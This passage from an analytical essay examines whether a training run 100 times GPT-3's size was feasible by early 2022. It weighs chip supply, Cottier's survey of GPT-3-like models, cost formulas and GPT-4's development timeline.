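The H100 shortage of 2023 later showed why it helps to separate these causes. An Nvidia executive told VentureBeat that the problem was less a lack of GPUs than getting them to market. A chip still waiting for a server or a network could not be used in a cluster. CoreWeave said it had supplied leading laboratories with H100s since April, and expected Google's cloud customers to wait until the last quarter of the year.

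### One buyer or several

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $8.2bn over the four quarters after July 2020. An order from one company that month for 39,000 A100s, to be delivered over the following year, would have made up less than 6% of that, or about 8% if a quarter of the revenue was for networking. Nvidia could probably have served such a customer, especially one that paid early. A 90-day run would have had to start by October 2021 to finish within Jones's 18 months, so a year's wait for chips would have left just enough time. If the run took seven months, as the limits on batch size suggest it might have, the company would have had to start by June 2021, before the last chips arrived.

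If three companies had each wanted 39,000 A100s in the quarter to January 2021, their orders would have totalled $1.4bn, equal to Nvidia's entire data-centre computing revenue for that quarter. To fill those orders, Nvidia would have had to turn away every other customer and sell nothing but A100s. A race between several companies could not have started within months, as Jones himself warned.

Google complicates this picture because it designs its own accelerators and did not have to compete for Nvidia's. The hundredfold run would have needed about 34,000 TPU v4s. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 66,000 in November and December 2022 alone. Those deliveries came too late to settle how many it could have had in 2020, but they show how quickly a company with its own chip could eventually build up a supply.

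Other later evidence also counts against a lasting shortage. A 2023 essay by Brian, arguing that AI progress would slow, quotes an estimate from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that the largest technology companies could feasibly train a model on 100,000 A100s for about three months. At OPT's useful speed, that would be 2.7 times the computing of the hundredfold run. SemiAnalysis estimated that the hardware would cost a few billion dollars, which was within those companies' data-centre budgets. It considered another tenfold increase in model size infeasible, since even a million A100s would take more than two years. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 by then, using an estimated two thirds of the hundredfold run's computing.

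Chip supply therefore weakens the claim about speed much more than the claim about capacity. One determined company could have obtained the hardware in about a year, but nobody could have obtained it in a few months without chips already on order.

### Supply in 2026

By 2026 the hundredfold run would have needed only a small share of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $89.0bn in the quarter to July, according to its *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*, 78 times what it was in the quarter when A100s began shipping. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total computing power of AI chips sold at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Jones's project needed 39,000 A100s, which equal about 12,300 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, so the total would be enough for some 1,200 clusters of that size.

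Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, enough for more than 160 hundredfold clusters. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, about 30 times what 39,000 A100s would have drawn.

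Buyers still complain of shortages. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research division at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that "we're all supply constrained" and that his teams' main request was for more GPUs. If researchers at the largest maker of AI chips cannot get as many as they want after a 78-fold rise in sales, complaints of scarcity in 2021 are weak evidence that a company willing to spend $1bn on one model could not have bought the chips it needed.

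## How soon others matched GPT-3, and the explanations given

One determined company could probably have bought the chips for a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-3's within about a year of Jones's post. But when his 18 months ended in January 2022, nobody had announced a run more than a few times the size of GPT-3's. The larger run may have been too hard to engineer, or nobody with the money may have wanted it. The dates when other models appeared and the circumstances of the teams that built them help to tell these explanations apart.

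### Thirteen models in 27 months

The fullest study of those dates is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts that Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in late 2022. He looked for every "GPT-3-like" model announced by 1 September 2022. To qualify, a model had to be dense (using all its parameters on every token), predict text one token at a time, take at least 10²³ FLOP to train (about a third of GPT-3's total), and have a reasonable amount of training data for its size. Cottier studied nine models in detail and questioned people who had worked on several of them. Many of his dates are estimates, because companies often announce a model long after training it.

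He found 13 such models, including GPT-3. The table shows ten of the others, with his judgement at the time of how each compared with GPT-3.

| Model and developer | Parameters | Training finished | Months after GPT-3's announcement | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | 7 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperClova, Naver | 204 billion | About May 2021 | 12 | May 2021 | Possibly equal |
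| Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 Labs | 178 billion | About June 2021 | 13 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | About July 2021 | 14 | October 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0, Inspur | 245 billion | About July 2021 | 14 | October 2021 | Probably equal |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu | 260 billion | About September 2021 | 16 | December 2021 | Probably equal |
| PaLM, Google | 540 billion | About November 2021 | 18 | April 2022 | Better |
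| OPT-175B, Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | 20 | May 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM, BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | 26 | July 2022 | Similar |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University | 130 billion | About July 2022 | 26 | August 2022 | Better |

The remaining two are LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters that was probably weaker than GPT-3, and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Rethink Priorities reports that Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from a well-funded company that does machine-learning research, or from a collaboration with one. But one of these companies, AI21 Labs, was an Israeli start-up that had raised only $34.5m before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo.

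Deliberate copying took longer. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had GPT-3's architecture and scored within 2% of it on the same tests. Meta's OPT-175B, published about 23 months after GPT-3, just met that standard, averaging about 2% lower on 14 tests. Readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly weaker than GPT-3 overall. He told the readers that he would probably not count OPT-175B as a successful replication if he were starting again.

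OPT-175B is the only successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 in his survey. The only other serious attempt he knew of, by EleutherAI, stopped at 20 billion parameters. But the 23 months are a poor measure of how hard the work was, because few teams wanted an exact copy. Researchers get more credit for a larger model or one in another language, and nine teams had finished such models before OPT-175B came out.

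The time from starting a project to having a trained model was much shorter than these delays. Cottier estimates 92 days for GPT-3 and 78 for OPT-175B, though the OPT-175B team had formed somewhat earlier. If other teams were similarly quick, most of the delay of a year or more before their models appeared came before they started work. BigScience, which needed 14 months of engineering, is a clear exception.

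Announcement dates can also be misleading. DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, and Cottier thinks DeepMind could have published it nine months sooner. He guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before announcing it. If so, Gopher came 14 months after GPT-3 instead of seven. Given such delays, an outsider in January 2022 could not have ruled out a secret run 100 times the size of GPT-3's, though none has come to light since.

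### The cost of trial and error

Cottier's cost estimates include the experiments and failed attempts that come before a final run.

| Model | Final run | All computing for the project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $12m ($5m–$33m) | $49m ($15m–$130m) | 4.1 |
| OPT-175B | $1.7m ($1.5m–$2.3m) | $6m ($4m–$10m) | 3.5 |

The brackets give his 90% confidence ranges. His figure for GPT-3's final run is more than twice the $5m that Jones used.

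These ratios are estimates. Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times as much computing as its final run, with a range of two to five, based on his own intuition and one researcher's opinion. That researcher told him that preliminary work almost certainly takes at least half the total, and that ten times the final run would not be shocking for a team learning from scratch. Another researcher advised having enough computing to train the model several times, since "the first try will probably not work".

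As an independent check, Meta's logbook shows that the OPT team had its cluster for nearly three times as long as the final model's computation required. EleutherAI used only about a third of its computing for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, so its total was about 1.5 times what the final run used. Stella Biderman, one of the model's developers, told Cottier that her team had already trained several smaller models and had "probably got a bit lucky".

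At GPT-3's costs, a run 100 times larger would cost $1.2bn, or $4.9bn including trial and error, which is nearly five times Jones's $1bn budget. At OPT-175B's costs, it would cost $170m, or $600m including trial and error, which is within that budget. Most of the difference is because OPT-175B was trained on A100s and GPT-3 on V100s. Both totals may be too high, because a team would do much of its trial and error on smaller models.

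### Computing power and skill

Cottier concluded that access to computing power was the largest obstacle for teams trying to match GPT-3, and machine-learning and engineering skill the second largest. He estimated that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries. Jones, by contrast, had guessed that GPT-3 cost $10m in labour and $5m in computing. Cottier admitted that his cost comparison understates the importance of skill, because experienced people can be hard to find even when their salaries are a small part of the budget.

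He was also asking who could match GPT-3, not why nobody far surpassed it. A shortage of $10m explains why most universities had no such model, but it cannot explain what Google did.

To show how skill can replace money, Cottier wrote the cost of a project's computing as

total cost = K × Q × C × D / U

Q is the number of FLOP in the final run, and C is the on-demand rental price per FLOP, assuming the chips run at peak speed. D is the fraction of that price the team pays, which is lower for long rentals and lower still for a company that owns its chips. U is utilisation, and K is the ratio of total computing to the computing in the final run. Experienced teams get a higher U and a lower K. For GPT-3's arithmetic on rented A100s, Q × C is about $820,000. The results for his three examples are as follows.

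| Team | Utilisation (U) | Total ÷ final run (K) | Share of rental price (D) | Cost of matching GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 50% | 2 | 0.30 | $1.0m |
| Start-up with four experienced engineers | 40% | 4 | 0.35 | $2.9m |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 30% | 5 | 0.63 | $8.6m |

Allowing for uncertainty, he put the budgets at about $2m for a leading laboratory and $10m for the four people. The least experienced team pays nearly nine times as much as the leading laboratory. The laboratory's higher utilisation and fewer failed attempts account for a factor of about four, and its cheaper chips, which have nothing to do with skill, account for another factor of two.

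The same formula gives $100m to $860m for a run 100 times larger, so even the weakest of these teams would spend less than Jones's $1bn. But this assumes that utilisation and the number of failed attempts would stay the same at that size, which is what the dispute over engineering is about. The formula also leaves out time. Cottier called it flawed but was 70% confident that its results were accurate to within a factor of two.

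### GPT-4

The best test of a much larger run is GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI wrote that training had finished in August 2022, 25 months after Jones's post and seven months after his limit. The company declined to disclose the model's size, its hardware or the amount of computing used to train it.

In its announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4's training run "unprecedentedly stable", at least by its own standards, and said GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict. It had forecast the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. OpenAI also said that over two years it had rebuilt its training software and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft. About a year before the announcement, it had trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new system, and had found and fixed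 some bugs.

All the figures for the run's size come from outsiders. Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 67 times GPT-3's total. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their peak speed. The two figures are consistent, because a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would need 39,000 A100s, and two thirds of that is 26,000.

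SemiAnalysis blamed the low utilisation partly on frequent failures that forced the run to restart from checkpoints. OpenAI's account sounds very different, but both could be true if OpenAI meant that the loss behaved well and SemiAnalysis was describing broken hardware. OpenAI had a commercial reason to present the run favourably and published no logbook, so its remark is weaker evidence than Meta's or BigScience's notes. Still, the model worked, so a run of nearly the size Jones imagined was possible with the A100, a chip already on sale when he wrote.

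GPT-4 also probably avoided some of the difficulty people associated with such a run. According to SemiAnalysis, it was a mixture of experts that used about 280 billion parameters per token, only 1.6 times as many as GPT-3, and most of the extra computing went on processing more text. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had explained the advantage of this. Using its formula, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, could match GPT-3's loss with a third of the computing.

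A training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would need a dense model of about 510 billion parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, smaller than the one Microsoft and Nvidia had finished by July 2021. Engineers therefore did not need to learn how to train a model with 17.5 trillion parameters. But a company planning the run in 2020 would not have known this, and it would have had to collect 10 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

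The timing of GPT-4 fits a steady increase better than a sudden jump. Using Epoch AI's data, Cottier extended two pre-GPT-3 trends in the computing used to train language models. The slower trend grew about sixfold a year, so it reached GPT-3's total in October 2021 and would reach GPT-4's estimated total in early 2024. The faster trend grew about thirteenfold a year, reaching GPT-3's total in February 2021, and would reach GPT-4's in late 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-4 between the two dates projected for it.

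### Engineering, disbelief and reluctance to pay

Some readers of Jones's post had suspected from the start that engineering would prevent a jump. One asked whether engineers must learn to handle each size before moving to the next. Another thought AI depends on particular breakthroughs, which more parallel work does little to speed up, and guessed that companies were not scaling up "because we can't currently scale".

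In a related account, Brian Chau argued in a 2023 essay that leading research organisations had been constrained by talent, and that money for hardware had not seriously limited them. By talent he meant the ability to split the work inside a network so that many chips could do it at once. He expected the cost of hardware to become the main constraint. He also pointed out that researchers favour small changes to existing designs, because a new operation runs slowly until somebody writes fast code for it. This would hardly have hindered a larger GPT built from the same operations.

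Chau's point about talent fits the years before April 2021, when Nvidia released its software for combining the three kinds of parallelism. However, he was forecasting AI progress, not explaining a missing run from 2021, and he names no project that a lack of talent held back. His wider forecast, that progress was slowing or about to slow, was wrong.

Gwern thought the obstacle was disbelief in scaling. Replying to Jones's post in 2020, he wrote that Google's researchers were too practical to bet on scaling, and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence one module at a time, modelled on the brain. In a later comment he noted that others had imitated GPT-3 but nobody had gone far beyond it. He blamed companies in which nobody "truly believes in scaling" or wants to pay for it. He estimated that a much greater advance would cost about a tenth as much as a failed drug.

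Two years after GPT-3, Gwern (2022) reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organisations had built their own versions and that DeepMind and Google were prioritising scale. He still called scaling "a minority paradigm" that most researchers ignored or disliked. He also mentioned a continuing GPU shortage in which many people never got an A100, so he did not blame disbelief alone. He expected companies to routinely spend $10m on a run over the next two years, a hundredth of Jones's $1bn. Although he was an enthusiast who followed the field closely, he could not see that OpenAI was within about three months of finishing GPT-4.

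Jones came to blame the people who controlled the budgets. In April 2021, nine months after his post, he wrote that he found it "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a system ten times larger than GPT-3 within his 18-month period, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. PaLM, which used about eight times as much computing as GPT-3, finished training within that period and became public three months after it ended. Jones had assumed that others would react to GPT-3 roughly as he did, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

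He still believed there was an overhang, in that companies could run AI projects with vastly larger budgets, but said that persuading those with the money was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he was not unhappy about this.

Jones's explanation overlaps with Gwern's, but executives can believe that a larger model would work and still refuse to pay for it, perhaps because they doubt it would earn the money back. New evidence that scaling works would persuade executives who doubted that it did, while those unwilling to fund it would want to see customers or a threat from a competitor.

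The delay alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Companies would have produced a series of models slightly larger than GPT-3 if they doubted the value of scale and wanted only to keep up with OpenAI, if they believed in scale but had small budgets, or if their engineers had to master each size in turn. The actual models fit all three explanations, since Yuan 1.0 used about 1.1 times as much computing as GPT-3, Gopher nearly twice as much, and PaLM eight times as much.

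Huawei and several Chinese institutions trained PanGu-alpha, a model with about 200 billion parameters, on only about 40 billion tokens. Cottier excluded it because its training used too little compute. He could not tell from the outside whether the developers had run out of time or money, or had met a technical problem they could not solve, and he thought these explanations about equally likely.

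### Cases that separate the explanations

DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 about 11 months before Google did, although the two had the same parent company and could both use Google's chips. DeepMind trained Gopher in a Google data centre over 920 hours in November and December 2020. Geoffrey Irving, who joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that work on larger language models began soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but that she did not know whether it would have been a priority.

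Cottier concluded that Google's delay came mostly from its beliefs about scaling. The comparison with DeepMind supports this, since hardware can explain little of the gap, but the comparison is imperfect. PaLM took more than four times as much computing as Gopher, which may explain some of the extra months, and Irving may have brought useful experience from OpenAI. Gwern was also wrong when he wrote in 2020 that DeepMind did not believe in larger language models, because it was already working on them.

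DeepMind's next step is harder to explain by doubts about scale. It had beaten GPT-3 by the end of 2020, so it believed in scale and knew how to train a large model, and it had access to Google's chips. For Chinchilla, its researchers used the same amount of computing as for Gopher and tested how to use it better. They may have thought this more valuable than a larger run, or DeepMind may not have been willing to pay for one. Either way, that belief and skill did not lead straight to a hundredfold increase in computing.

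EleutherAI had conviction but depended entirely on donated computing. Two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. During training, each A100 ran at 117 trillion operations per second, or 38% of its peak, nearly twice the share that OpenAI got from its V100s with GPT-3. Sid Black, who contributed most to the model, told Cottier that the group could probably have matched GPT-3 with more GPUs. He later estimated a 40% to 50% chance that they had the necessary skill.

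Cottier thought this overconfident, because the group had never faced the problems of training a model nine times larger, but he gave it more than a 20% chance. EleutherAI's experience shows that a very small team could handle the engineering for models of up to 20 billion parameters, but also that belief was useless without hardware. It provides little evidence about the engineering of larger models, because the group ran out of chips before it reached the limits of its ability.

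BigScience is the best case for the engineering explanation, because it had computing worth about $3.4m from French research agencies and its members wanted to build a large model. It still spent months on a 104-billion-parameter model whose training kept diverging, and finished BLOOM 26 months after GPT-3. But much of this delay probably came from inexperience and a small staff. One leading engineer counted only about three people on the engineering side. AI21 Labs finished a model the same size as BLOOM a year earlier. A company with $1bn could have hired a larger and more experienced team, so 26 months is an upper limit on the delay at GPT-3's size. Experience with models of that size would have helped less with a training run that used 100 times the computing.

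OpenAI took 27 months from announcing GPT-3 to finish training GPT-4, although it had conviction, money from Microsoft and more experience than anyone else. If doubt and reluctance had been the only obstacles, it should have scaled up almost at once. The rebuilt software, the new supercomputer and the test run with GPT-3.5 account for much of that time. OpenAI's experience is therefore the strongest evidence that engineering and hardware delayed even a willing company. The test run also supports the readers who expected engineers to need to train models of intermediate size first, although OpenAI reports only one such step.

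OpenAI may not have hurried, though. Gwern complained in his later comment that it had been "resting on its laurels" while it turned itself into a software business. The two years of rebuilding, counted back from March 2023, began around March 2021, eight months after Jones's post. GPT-4 finished training about 17 months after the rebuilding began. If OpenAI had started in July 2020 and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in December 2021, just inside Jones's limit. But it would have needed some 25,000 A100s by autumn 2021, when Nvidia was selling far fewer of them than in 2022, and a few months' wait for chips would have made it miss the limit.
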